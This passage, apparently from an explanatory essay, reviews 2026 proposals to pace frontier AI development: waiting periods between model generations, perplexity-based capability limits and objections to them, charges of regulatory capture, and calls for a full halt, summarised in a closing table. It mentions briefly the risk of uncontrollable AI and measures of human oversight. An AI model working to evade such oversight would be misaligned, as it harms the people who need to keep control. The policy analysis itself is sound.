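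A 90-day wait would delay progress by much less than 90 days, because the company could keep working with its older models. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. During the wait, the company does 90 days' worth of work instead of about 112. Once the wait ends, it needs about 18 days with the new model to make up the difference. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when losing control would be the greatest worry.

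Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. On the same assumptions, this would delay the company by about three days if a model made research 25% faster, and by about seven if it doubled the speed of research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait later.

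Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If that is right, even a short delay can be useful when people already know of plenty that needs doing. It is less clear how they would use a longer delay if the main obstacle were that nobody knew how to tell whether a model was safe.

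### Limits on how capable models become

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on limits that could change over time, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

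A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested *perplexity*, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability *p* to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is called the *loss*, and:

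perplexity = e^loss

Companies could agree not to train a model with a perplexity below some number until they can understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a lower number is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 4.

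Many earlier rules relied on the computing power used in training, but companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought perplexity was a better measure for this reason, though not necessarily the right one for slowing development.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to limits based on loss:

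- Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It describes a model after its first stage of training, before *reinforcement learning* teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant.
- Companies could easily game it.
- A limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where they could keep improving models without changing the loss.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence of how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress. It compared openly published models whose base versions had the same perplexity, meaning that they predicted text equally well. Their scores on a general index of ability still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, so improvements that now take a year would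 take about two. The plausible range is 35% to 75%, which means that a year's improvements would take between roughly 16 months and almost three years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result would carry over, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve their models.

Kaplan's objections are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three that would help outsiders see what is happening inside a company: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These would be harder to summarise in one number, but a company would also find it harder to make all of them look better without changing what it does.

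### Regulatory capture, or too little too late?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to benefit itself, for example by supporting rules that keep out smaller rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

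The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A large company can pay for risk assessments and audits more easily than a new one can. But a waiting period would mainly restrict whoever had the most capable model and give its rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company looking for protection from regulators and courts would be unlikely to ask for either.

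In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection, about self-interest. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. At the time, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its later choice of a 14-day wait supports Karpf's point, because when the company was free to set its own limit, it chose one much shorter than it wanted the law to impose.

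Others want AI companies to stop. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down isn't enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI that nobody could control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay disaster by at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days by at most 12 to 18 months. The actual delays would be shorter because companies would keep making progress during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

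Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Häggström disagree mainly about safety, and a person's view of it largely determines whether they see a halt as a great waste or think the danger too great to be reassured by better cures for disease.

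A worldwide halt, unlike slower development, would let researchers study the most capable models without newer ones making their results out of date. But people would keep building existing models into their work, so a halt wouldn't stop entrenchment. If only one company stopped, the others could continue, perhaps with some of its former staff and customers. Stopping would keep that company's own decision reversible, but it would do the same for the rest of society only if the company's example persuaded others.

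The proposals would let different people reverse different decisions:

| Proposal | What it keeps reversible | For whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical optionality (Winter and Bullock) | When and how to regulate | Governments | Public money and scarce experts, while dependence on AI keeps growing |
| Reporting laws | Little by themselves, but people notice mistakes sooner | Regulators and the public | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy |
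| Pre-arranged safeguards (Mehta) | How widely companies use powerful models internally | Companies and regulators | Slower internal use and more testing |
| Tested alternatives (Tran) | An institution's reliance on an AI system | Hospitals, public agencies and the people they serve | Extra staff, trial runs and lower efficiency |
| Tools for slowing AI (the July letter) | Whether to slow development later | Governments and companies acting together | Research and diplomacy |
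| Waiting periods | Whether a new model helps build the next | Developers, and an agency if the law gives it a say | Days or weeks of delay for each model |
| Limits on ability | Whether to build more capable models | Companies and countries that take part | Later benefits, and more effort spent getting round the measure |
| Full halt | Whether to go beyond today's models | Everyone if all developers stop, otherwise mainly the company that does | The benefits of better models, and any lead over rivals |
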